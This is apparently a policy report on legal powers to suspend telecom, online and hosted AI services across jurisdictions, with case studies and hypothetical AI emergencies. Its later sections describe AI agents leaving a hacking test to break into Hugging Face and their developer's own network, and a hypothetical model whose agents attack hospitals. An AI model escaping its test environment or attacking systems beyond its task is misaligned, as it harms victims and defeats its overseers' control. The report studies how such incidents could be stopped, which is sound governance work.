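India has separate powers for networks and for online services. Under the Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, issued in November 2024, the national home secretary or a state home secretary can suspend telecom services in a public emergency or for public safety. If neither is available, an authorised senior official can sign the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons and specify the area, service and duration, and a committee then reviews it.

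These safeguards follow a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, on the long communications blackout in Kashmir. The court held that the government must publish its orders, may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must keep restrictions proportionate. Officials usually suspend mobile data across whole districts, often to control protests or prevent cheating in exams, though an order could in theory cover only the lines into one data centre.

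Section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the government order any intermediary, including a host or an internet provider, to block public access to particular information or services on grounds such as national security and public order. The affected company normally gets a hearing. In an emergency, the IT ministry's top official can order the block at once, and a committee must consider it within 48 hours.

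On June 29, 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash with China, India used section 69A to ban 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. TikTok disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian app stores the next day. Court injunctions blocked the US government's attempt to remove the same two apps that year. India's order was much more effective at keeping TikTok from the public, but it did not stop TikTok's servers, and it is unclear whether section 69A would stop an AI system that a company ran only for itself.

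China's Cybersecurity Law allows authorities, with the State Council's decision or approval, to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region to protect national security and public order or respond to a major security incident. The amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026, kept this power. The law does not set a maximum duration for a regional restriction or a special procedure for challenging it.

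Chinese regulators can stop a single AI service without a regional cutoff. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let them order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked within China if it breaks the rules. A rule violation is easier to establish than a national emergency, and providers need the regulators' goodwill to stay in business.

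### Internet shutdowns in practice

A government can disconnect a country in less than an hour if the law obliges a few telecom companies to obey. Early on January 28, 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew almost all of the country's routes from the global network within about half an hour, according to the monitoring company Renesys. Vodafone said that Egyptian law required it to comply with the government's order. The provider Noor Group stayed connected for about three more days, so the order did not cut every connection at first.

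Such cutoffs have become common. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, the most it had recorded until then. Myanmar accounted for 85 and India for 84. The count includes blocks on major platforms as well as complete blackouts. Turkey took measures of this kind in March 2025, when it restricted TikTok, WhatsApp and X during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

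Suspending services quickly is harder in a country with many independent networks, and a large data centre may have several connections of its own. Cutting links at the border is also imprecise. Zhu (2026), in *Internet Architecture*, considers how the United States might keep foreign users away from restricted AI services, and notes that disconnecting the main link to a country could cut off everyone there.

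The economic cost of a shutdown is large, though estimates depend on the method. The OECD put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown at about $90 million, counting mainly lost telecom and internet revenue. Deloitte estimated in a 2016 study for Facebook that a highly connected country loses $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, a national shutdown would cost a country of 68 million people, about the population of the UK, roughly $160 million a day. Economies have become more dependent on the internet since then. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, estimated worldwide losses of $7.7 billion in 2024. Such models assume that an hour offline destroys a fixed share of economic activity, but some purchases are only delayed.

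Internet shutdowns may not restore order. Jan Rydzak, then a researcher at Stanford University, studied protests in India in 2016 and found that violence increased during shutdowns. The finding is hard to interpret because officials tend to cut the internet where they already expect trouble, but it does not support the usual claim that shutdowns calm a crisis.

The harm that shutdowns do to individuals is easier to trace. When the Taliban cut Afghanistan's internet and phone links for about two days from September 29, 2025, flights stopped, banks could not operate normally and aid agencies lost contact with staff. In Sudan, a blackout in February 2024 stopped the mobile payments that kept volunteer kitchens supplied, and many kitchens closed while people nearby were going hungry.

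## Does an order from one country take effect in another?

An order from one country normally has no legal force in another, because a state can enforce its law only on its own territory. It can still stop a service abroad in three ways:

- The provider has staff, customers or money in the country that issued the order, and obeys to protect them.
- The authorities where the servers are agree to act.
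- The provider complies although the order may not bind it.

Providers have cut off services within days, both under pressure and by complying voluntarily. Joint police operations have reached hundreds of servers at once, but they can take two years or more to prepare.

### A worldwide order from a Canadian court

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. In 2011 it sued its distributor, Datalink, alleging that Datalink had used Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink disobeyed several court orders, left the province and kept selling through its websites from an unknown location. Equustek could not get the hosting companies to remove the sites, so it asked Google to stop listing them.

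Google blocked more than 300 Datalink sites from its Canadian search results, but most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada. In June 2014 a British Columbia judge ordered Google to remove the sites from its results worldwide until the trial ended. The judge called Google an innocent bystander but found no other practical way to stop the sales.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two. Google did business in British Columbia, which gave the province's courts authority over the company. The majority held that a court with such authority can control a company's conduct anywhere in the world if the order would otherwise be ineffective. It added that Google would have to act only where it controlled its search engine, not around the world. The two dissenting judges thought Equustek had other options, such as pursuing Datalink's assets in France. The majority's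 reasoning could also apply to a cloud account or a hosted AI model, which a provider can usually disable everywhere from one place.

Google then sued in California, where Equustek did not defend the case. In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Equustek from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States. Judge Edward Davila relied on section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's material. He did not decide whether the order violated the First Amendment or international comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' legal systems.

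Google cited the California ruling when it asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to lift or change its order. The judge refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). The California ruling meant only that nobody could use US courts to enforce the order. No US law required Google to list Datalink's sites, so Google could obey the Canadian court without breaking US law.

Google had complied worldwide since 2014, so the order took effect even in the United States, where a court later refused to enforce it. But people could still reach Datalink's delisted websites by other means, and the company kept creating new ones. By 2017 the Canadian court had issued nine further orders to cover the new sites.

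### Brazil's suspension of X

A country can also act against a company that has withdrawn its staff. In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ordered the social network X to block users linked to misinformation about the January 2023 riot in Brasília. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused and called the orders censorship. International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024) reports that the company then closed its Brazilian office and that Moraes ordered it to appoint a new legal representative.

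On August 30 Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil. The suspension would last until X obeyed the court's earlier orders, paid its fines and named a representative, according to the text that another justice, Zanin (2024), quoted in his vote. Ensegundos.do (2024) reported that the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, had 24 hours to carry it out. Moraes also ordered Apple, Google and internet providers directly to obstruct access, but he suspended the item containing those instructions the same day (Moraes, 2024), so the blocking went through Anatel.

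X's 20 million Brazilian users lost access that weekend, according to Fortune (2024). Anyone who used a VPN to get around the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais ($8,900) a day.

One internet provider, Musk's satellite company Starlink, informally told Anatel that it would not block X, Carvalho (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*. Moraes had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to collect X's fines, reasoning that both companies belonged to the same corporate group. Starlink refused on September 1 and gave in on September 3, according to Agência Brasil's *Starlink reverses stance, begins blocking X in Brazil* (2024). It still called the freeze illegal in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order*.

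JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024) reported that Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais from the two companies' accounts to the treasury on September 11. X later met the remaining conditions, and Moraes let it return on October 8.

Brazil succeeded because Starlink had money and customers in the country, even though X no longer had an office there. A drawback of this method is that it made Starlink liable for X's debts, although the two companies did not have the same shareholders. Brazil also had to maintain the block. In mid-September, many Brazilians regained access when X began routing its traffic through Cloudflare, and Anatel needed Cloudflare's help to isolate that traffic.

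The Brazilian order left X running everywhere else, while the Canadian order changed Google's results worldwide, mainly because the two courts ordered different things. Moraes ordered a block within Brazil, which local companies could carry out. A worldwide shutdown would have required X's cooperation or an order that American courts were willing to enforce.

### Asking another country to act

If a provider has no assets or business in the country that wants to suspend its service, that country needs help from the country where the servers are. The formal procedure is *mutual legal assistance*, usually under a treaty. Suppose a US prosecutor wants German police to seize a server in Frankfurt. The prosecutor drafts a request, and the Justice Department checks it and sends it to Germany's central authority. German officials then check that the request complies with German law, which may require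 the conduct to be a crime in Germany too. A local prosecutor may also need a judge's approval before the police can act.

Any of these officials can send the request back with questions. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. A 2014 assessment by members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that responses normally took six to 24 months. Both figures are old and mostly reflect requests for evidence. Police forces that already work together can act much faster, particularly if each has its own investigation and can seize servers under its own law.

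The Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and took effect in July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. Article 35 requires each party to have a contact point available at any hour to help with investigations. The contact can give technical advice, help locate suspects and arrange for a provider to preserve data that it might otherwise delete.

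This network makes it faster to find the right official, but it does not create a power to switch off a service. If an attack is coming from a server in Frankfurt at 3 a.m., the German contact can have the server's logs preserved and find the prosecutor on duty, but German law still determines whether anyone may disconnect the server.

The Convention's search and seizure rules are its closest equivalent to a power to cut off a service. Each party must let its own authorities seize computer systems and make data on them inaccessible, and a party can ask another to search for and seize data. Such a seizure may stop a service, as the FBI's raids on shared servers did. But these powers are only for criminal investigations, so they would not help if an AI system were dangerous and nobody had yet committed a crime.

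### Why cross-border data laws do not stop services

The newest cross-border laws are much faster than mutual legal assistance, but they can be used only to obtain data. The best known is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, passed during a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to preserve, copy or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. It also allows agreements, such as those with the United Kingdom and Australia, under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers.

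A provider can comply with a CLOUD Act order for files on a server in Frankfurt without Germany's help because its employees can copy the files remotely from the United States. The Act requires nothing more of the provider, and the customer's service keeps running.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation of 2023 also covers only evidence. It lets an authority in one EU country order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Governments can evidently agree on a cross-border procedure that works in hours, at least for evidence, where a mistake exposes private information but does not usually shut down anyone's business.

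The United Nations cybercrime convention will not fill the gap soon. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 parties to take effect. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it as of December 4, 2026, but only three had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States has not signed. Signature closes on December 31, 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

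The convention also deals mainly with investigating crime and sharing electronic evidence. Some governments want a protocol that would go further. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China's proposal could make companies that supply technical support or payment services liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Such a rule would give hosts a strong reason to cut off suspicious customers without waiting for an order. The EU and its members want evidence of a gap before they accept new offences, and Britain has asked for a similar test. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

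### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Police can stop a service in many countries at once if they prepare the action together. Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. Its control servers were in many countries, so closing only some would have let the operators rebuild from the rest.

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over several hundred of the servers that controlled the Emotet malware, each acting on its own territory under its own law. The EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. After the takeover, police redirected infected computers to servers they controlled and sent them a file set to remove Emotet on April 25. New versions of Emotet appeared that November.

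Operation Endgame, which began as a German initiative in 2022, applied the same method to malware that gives ransomware attackers access to systems. It has had several rounds, as this table shows.

| Action | Countries taking part | Servers taken down or disrupted | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | 8 | Several hundred | About two and a half years |
| Endgame, May 2024 | 13 | More than 100 | About two years |
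| Endgame, May 2025 | 7 | About 300 | A year after the previous round |
| Endgame, November 2025 | 11 | More than 1,000 | Six months after the previous round |

The shorter intervals suggest that cooperation gets quicker once investigators know one another and have mapped the criminals' suppliers. They do not measure the preparation time for each target, since work on several targets could overlap.

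These operations needed every important country to take part. Much of the infrastructure was in Europe and North America, where police already had treaties, liaison officers and common procedures. Police could not use these arrangements to seize a server in Russia or to arrest most of the suspects they named there.

Much of the preparation time went into identifying servers and suspects and building criminal cases. An operation against one known server could take far less time to prepare. But each additional country adds another legal system, and a surprise operation requires every country to be ready on the same day.

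### European sanctions and an Indian refinery

The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on July 18, 2025, because of its links to Russia. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. India had not imposed the sanctions and did not have to enforce them.

By July 28 Microsoft had cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other tools. The refiner had bought these from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Outlook Business reported that Nayara received no warning and that its internal communications collapsed immediately. The company also lost access to its own data.

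Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order restoring its Microsoft services. It argued that its licences were valid and that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension. In a public statement, it accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's sanctions. The court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored access before the next hearing, and Nayara's lawyer informed the court, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

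WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) quotes Nayara as saying that the court disposed of the case in its favour. But Microsoft had already restored Nayara's services, so the court had little reason to decide whether EU sanctions could justify a cutoff in India. The lawsuit probably influenced Microsoft, since the company reversed its decision within days of the filing. Microsoft also said it was discussing continued service with the EU, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason.

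How voluntary the suspension was depends on how Microsoft supplied the services. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and any business done at least partly there. They would not normally bind an Indian subsidiary serving an Indian customer from India. But if an Irish subsidiary or a European data centre helped provide the services, Microsoft had a stronger reason to think it was legally obliged to stop. A multinational provider may not be able to determine quickly whether its European operations are involved, and suspending the customer protects its much larger European business in the meantime.

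The EU therefore disrupted a company in India without help from any Indian official. The company got its service back just as quickly because Microsoft also had a subsidiary, customers and assets in India. When a provider operates in two countries, the courts of one can make it restore a service that it suspended under the other's order.

### When two countries' laws conflict

A provider can resolve many apparent conflicts between countries' laws by obeying the stricter one. If one country forbids a service and another merely permits it, switching the service off breaks neither country's law, as the British Columbia judge told Google. The laws do conflict when one country orders a cutoff and another requires the service to continue.

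A provider facing conflicting laws in two countries can ask either government for an exemption, or apply different rules to customers in each country. If neither works, it has to decide which law to break. It will usually compare the penalties and the value of its business in each country, which favours governments with large markets.

*Blocking statutes* forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's 1996 statute covers listed US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and a 2018 update added the Iran sanctions that the United States was restoring. A company that would suffer serious harm by ignoring the US rules can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with them.

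The EU's highest court applied the statute to a communications cutoff in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Soon after the United States restored sanctions on the Iranian bank, Telekom Deutschland terminated the phone and internet contracts of its Hamburg branch without giving a reason. The bank said it depended on these services to do business.

The court held that the statute applied even though no US authority had ordered Telekom to act. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was complying with US sanctions, the company would have to prove that it had another reason for the termination. If it could not, the German courts could cancel the termination. But they also had to consider whether this would harm Telekom disproportionately, since its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. A blocking statute can therefore give a customer a remedy without fully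 protecting the provider from the foreign penalty.

The statute would not have helped Anthropic's European customers in June 2026, because its list does not include US export control law. The Commission could propose adding other US laws, but that would take much longer than the 18 days the restrictions lasted. China's rules are broader. Since 2021 its commerce ministry has been able to order companies not to comply with a foreign measure it considers unjustified, and Chinese parties can sue companies that comply anyway.

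Conflicts also arise when countries ask for data. Canadian police ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to hand over information about customers whose accounts used servers in France, Britain and Australia. French law restricts such disclosures outside official channels. In September 2025 an Ontario court refused to cancel the order, partly because OVHcloud did business in Canada, and the company appealed.

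### Does the United States have worldwide reach through its cloud companies?

After the June order disabled two Anthropic models everywhere, some commentators argued that American law applies to American operators wherever they build. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* argued this about the new sites planned in Alberta and Saskatchewan. "When the operator is American, it answers to Washington", the article says, adding that a data centre's location does not protect the model inside it from a shutdown order.

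An American order to suspend a hosted model would probably take effect in other countries if an American developer controls the model, because the developer can disable it worldwide. Market shares suggest that American orders could also affect many other services abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of worldwide cloud infrastructure spending in 2025, according to the research firm Synergy. In Europe, local providers had about 15% of the market.

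Most US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches, but not subsidiaries organised under another country's law, except in the Iran and Cuba programmes. A German company that rents servers from a US provider's Irish subsidiary may therefore fall outside them, but if American staff or systems help run the service, the sanctions may still apply to what those staff and systems do. In practice, a parent company can usually tell a subsidiary to stop serving a customer, whatever the subsidiary's contract with that customer says.

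US providers have tried to reassure foreign customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that partners could maintain the service if it lost the case. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with local management and staff who live in the EU. These measures could delay a US order and make it harder to carry out. But Amazon still owns its European cloud, and a promise to sue does not allow a company to ignore an order while the case continues.

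The limits of American authority are much clearer when the provider is outside the United States. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent lead the cloud market in mainland China, and Chinese developers can run their models on these companies' services instead of an American host's. US sanctions could make banks and foreign suppliers avoid these companies, but no US official can order a data centre in Hangzhou to disconnect a customer. The Chinese government could also forbid the companies to comply with a US order.

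European companies such as OVHcloud, Hetzner and Scaleway give customers another way to avoid US control, although the OVHcloud case shows that a provider with business abroad is still exposed to orders there. Some of these providers also depend on American chips and software. Export controls can stop new deliveries and sometimes support, but chips a company already owns normally keep working. The Russian host Aeza kept its network running despite US sanctions.

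The US government can quickly reach a large share of the world's commercial computing, especially the most advanced hosted models, whose leading developers are American. It has much less power over an operator who chooses suppliers to avoid US control. EU and Chinese orders have the same limit. They are effective against companies that want to keep doing business in those markets, but much weaker against companies that do not, as Italy's order to DeepSeek showed.

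## Where would these powers fail in an AI emergency?

Existing powers could probably stop a hosted AI model within about a day if its developer is known and obeys orders. They are much weaker when nobody can identify the operator, when the harm has not happened yet, or when the model runs only inside the company that built it. This section uses two hypothetical emergencies to show which powers would apply, then checks that analysis against a real breach in July 2026.

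### A known company's model

Suppose a Californian developer offers a model through its own interface and two other companies' cloud services. One Saturday morning, agents that customers have built on the model start breaking into hospital computers in the United States, Germany and Australia, although no customer told them to. Two hospitals have to turn ambulances away. The developer accepts that its model is causing the break-ins, but it expects to fix the fault by Monday and refuses to withdraw the model in the meantime.

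The table shows how the main powers would apply to this case. The times are estimates based on earlier cases, such as the June order to Anthropic and Microsoft's court orders. They run from when an official, a company or a victim decides to act.

| Power | Is the trigger met? | Addressee | Proof needed | Earliest effect (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' contracts | Yes, a security risk to others | None; each cloud company acts itself | Reasonable belief | 1 to 6 hours, if both agree |
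| Export control letter | Disputed | The developer | Officials' own finding of risk | 5 to 24 hours |
| US court order for a hospital | Probably | The developer | Sworn evidence of immediate and irreparable injury | 1 to 3 days |
| US sanctions | No, the threat is not foreign | None | Not applicable | None |
| US wartime power over wires | No, there is no war or threat of war | None | Not applicable | None |
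| AI Act request to withdraw the model | Probably | The developer | That withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | 1 to 3 days if the developer agrees; otherwise a fine months later |
| European data protection order | Possibly | The developer's European company | Unlawful use of personal data | 1 to 3 days, in one country |
| Australian direction | Yes, if the hospitals count as critical infrastructure | Operators in Australia | Serious harm that the operator cannot or will not deal with | 1 to 2 days, in Australia |

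The developer is easy to find, so the main difficulty is having legal grounds to compel it. An export control letter is the fastest way to do so, but lawyers dispute its legal basis. If the developer had learned since June to verify its users' nationality, it could also comply with the letter while still serving Americans, whose agents could keep attacking hospitals.

A hospital could ask a US court for a temporary restraining order, but it would have to show that it was likely to win its case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access to a computer without authorisation, but no person intended these break-ins. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability for an autonomous agent's actions as an open question. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* takes a similar view of the July breach, which would probably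 have violated the Act if a human had carried it out. The hospital could also claim negligence, which does not require intent.

The hospital might also get a narrower order than the emergency calls for. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal injunction should not be broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. A judge could therefore order the developer only to keep its model away from that hospital's computers. To get the whole model withdrawn, the hospital would have to show that nothing less would protect it, which might be true if the developer could not control what the agents attacked.

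If the developer rents all its computing from the two cloud providers, they could together stop the model within hours. Their contracts probably allow this, but they would be cutting off a major customer against its wishes, and no one could require them to. German and Australian authorities could help hospitals in their own countries, but the model would keep running in California.

### A system with no known operator

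Suppose an AI system is running on three servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, rented through accounts that someone opened with stolen identities. The system has broken into several companies in the United States and Germany, and a security firm has traced the attacks to the three servers. Nobody knows who started the system or whether anyone still controls it.

| Power | Is the trigger met? | Addressee | Proof needed | Earliest effect (estimate) |
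|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies' contracts | Yes, break-ins and false identities | None; each host acts itself | Reasonable belief | 2 to 24 hours for each host |
| US civil order | Yes, if a victim sues | The US host | Sworn evidence linking the server to the attacks | 2 to 7 days, including preparation |
| US seizure warrant | Yes, a suspected crime | The US host | Probable cause | 12 to 48 hours |
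| German seizure | Yes, a suspected crime | The German host | Suspicion of a crime under German law | 1 to 3 days after a prosecutor takes the case |
| Singaporean emergency direction | Only if the system threatens Singapore | The Singaporean host | A serious and imminent threat | 1 to 3 days |
| Formal US requests to Germany and Singapore | Yes | The two governments | Evidence that satisfies the law of both countries | Months |
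| US sanctions | Unknown | Nobody to designate | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in property | None until someone identifies the operator |
| Export control letter | Doubtful | The US host | Officials' own finding of risk | Uncertain |
| AI Act request | Doubtful | No known provider | A provider and a breach or systemic risk | None |

The missing operator is a smaller problem for courts and hosts than for other authorities. Microsoft, for example, regularly obtains court orders against unidentified defendants. Sanctions, however, require a person or organisation to designate, and an AI system is not a legal person. An export control letter to the Virginia host would conflict with the Commerce Department's 2009 opinion on rented computing.

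In Germany, prosecutors can order a seizure without waiting for a judge if the delay would put evidence at risk. They would need a German investigation, which the attacks on German companies could justify. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 lets a minister direct any organisation to act against a serious and imminent threat to the country's essential services, security, economy or public safety. The minister might lack grounds to use this power because the known victims are outside Singapore. Police in Singapore could instead seize the server as property used in a crime.

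Each country therefore has a usable power, but no official has authority over all three servers. Within a week of learning about the system, police forces that already work together could perhaps coordinate to act on the same day. This estimate is optimistic compared with the Emotet and Endgame operations, though those had many more targets.

A joint action succeeds only if every participant acts. If three hosts decide independently and each has a 90% chance of acting within a day, the chance that all three act in time is about 73%. With ten hosts, it would be about 35%.

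Review is also a problem, because no operator is likely to appear in court and challenge the evidence. Other customers are the most likely to object. If the small firm's customer-service chatbot ran on the same physical machine in Frankfurt, a seizure would take it offline too, and the firm could complain only afterwards.

### Dangers that no power clearly covers

The US government has fewer emergency powers over an American company that loses control of its model than over a foreign company using American servers. A President could declare a national emergency over the hospital attacks within minutes, but neither IEEPA nor the wartime power over wire communications would clearly authorise an order to the developer.

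Another gap appears when people fear a harm that has not happened. Suppose tests show that the Californian model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody has tried. Nobody has an obvious legal claim, and police may have no crime to investigate. A court can act on a threatened injury, but applicants must show that it is imminent and would affect them in particular. European and British law is more flexible here, because the Commission can act on a systemic risk and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act covers emergencies that are about to occur.

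The June order shows that US officials can sometimes use export controls to act on feared harm, but the dispute over the jailbreak shows how hard it is to prove that such a fear is justified. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the related problem for US lawmakers of how to deal with serious incidents during testing and training that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe.

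If a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to cut off. An export control letter would reach only the foreign employees who use the model, and the AI Act's research exemption may put it beyond the Commission's powers. Yet these models can be the most dangerous. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. If the developer rents its servers, the cloud company could suspend the account, but it might never learn of the danger.

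### Many copies and many companies

None of the powers in the two tables lets one official order every provider to stop serving the same system. Sanctions come closest, because a single designation binds all US companies, but they require a named target with a foreign link. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that governments have not designated any international body to coordinate responses to AI incidents. The Budapest Convention's network of contact points could pass on a warning, but each contact would have to persuade a local prosecutor or host to act.

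Open-weight models make this problem much worse. If the model in the first scenario were open-weight, its developer could ask download sites to remove the files, but the authorities would still face something like the second scenario for every dangerous copy. Most copies would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. *Van Loon* would not prevent an order against the machine running a particular copy, but officials would first have to find that machine.

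A leak or theft can create the same problem for a model that its developer meant to keep private, because no suspension order can recall the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaked or stolen weights could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond to an emergency, and therefore treats protecting them as part of emergency planning.

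### Late orders and forged orders

Courts and officials would often be slower than the system they were trying to stop. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, with most of the work done on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). If a victim detected such an attack on its busiest day and obtained a restraining order the next day, it would have matched Microsoft's fastest cases, but most of the damage would already have happened.

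A provider must also verify that an urgent order is real. In June, Anthropic had spent hours talking to officials before the letter arrived, so it had little reason to doubt who sent it. A night-shift technician in Singapore might instead get an email from someone claiming to be an FBI agent who wants a server disconnected at once. Obeying a forged order could let a criminal shut down a competitor or a hospital, but checking a real one with the company's lawyers could delay the shutdown until morning.

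In 2021 hackers obtained customer information from Apple and Meta by sending forged emergency data requests from hijacked police email accounts. Forged suspension orders could work the same way and might do more damage. Providers could verify an order by calling back on a number agreed in advance or requiring a digital signature, but there is no widely tested system for authenticating urgent suspension orders, especially those from abroad.

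### The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for solutions to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, was responsible for most of the intrusion.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. The attackers' last recorded action came on July 13, after the company's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack three days later. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who had been running it.

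OpenAI learned of its role a week after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. In the intervening days, the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on July 20 its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had protected its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch the models off, and for days it did not know that it needed to.

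OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, but on-call staff decided the test could continue (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). On July 5, after another alert, OpenAI took one compromised service offline, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. The managers handling that incident did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The detection stage lasted about eight weeks counted from the first warning, or 11 days counted from July 8, when the agents regained internet access.

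OpenAI took days to shut the models down, even though it owned them and wanted them stopped. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work using the family of internal models. On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model responsible. On July 29, nine days after identifying the problem, it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been receiving little traffic, according to its technical report. An outside authority would depend on the same staff to find every copy, and would have to decide whether to believe them when they said they had finished.

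No public authority is known to have ordered anyone to stop anything during the breach. OpenAI's account of its response mentions lawyers, outside security experts and the affected companies, but no government order. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. The incident had ended a month earlier, and these steps, like the European Commission's later requests, were meant to obtain information about it.

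The US government had paid attention to one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to its release. After the breach, Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, mentioned the limits on the model's launch. Those limits had ended on July 8, the same day the agents regained internet access. They did not address what the model might do in OpenAI's own tests, where the company had deliberately reduced its safeguards.

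The breach resembled first one scenario and then the other. For a week, Hugging Face faced an attacker whose operator was unknown. It could have sued unidentified defendants or asked other companies to close accounts used in the attack, but neither step would have stopped the models at their source. Once OpenAI recognised the models as its own, the case involved a known company, which cooperated.

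If OpenAI had refused to stop, Hugging Face's best option would probably have been to ask a California court to order OpenAI to keep its models away from Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had a clear injury, detailed records and a defendant nearby. It would still have faced the uncertainty about intent under the hacking law, although negligence would have been easier to argue after the missed warnings. Commerce and the Commission would have had weaker grounds, because the main model had no customers.

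Cutting off AI models too broadly could also hinder the investigation of an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. An emergency order against all models with strong hacking skills might have stopped Hugging Face, the victim, from using GLM-5.2.

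### Would the government have been told?

A government cannot use emergency powers to respond to an incident it does not know about, and OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this one. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", defined the same way in all three states. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour.

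OpenAI could dispute parts of that definition. The agents may have used every available means to solve the task without trying to deceive anyone. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, though not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the catastrophic risk requirement the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm. They criticise the law for making companies report an incident only once they know how serious it is, when reports are meant to help the government find that out.

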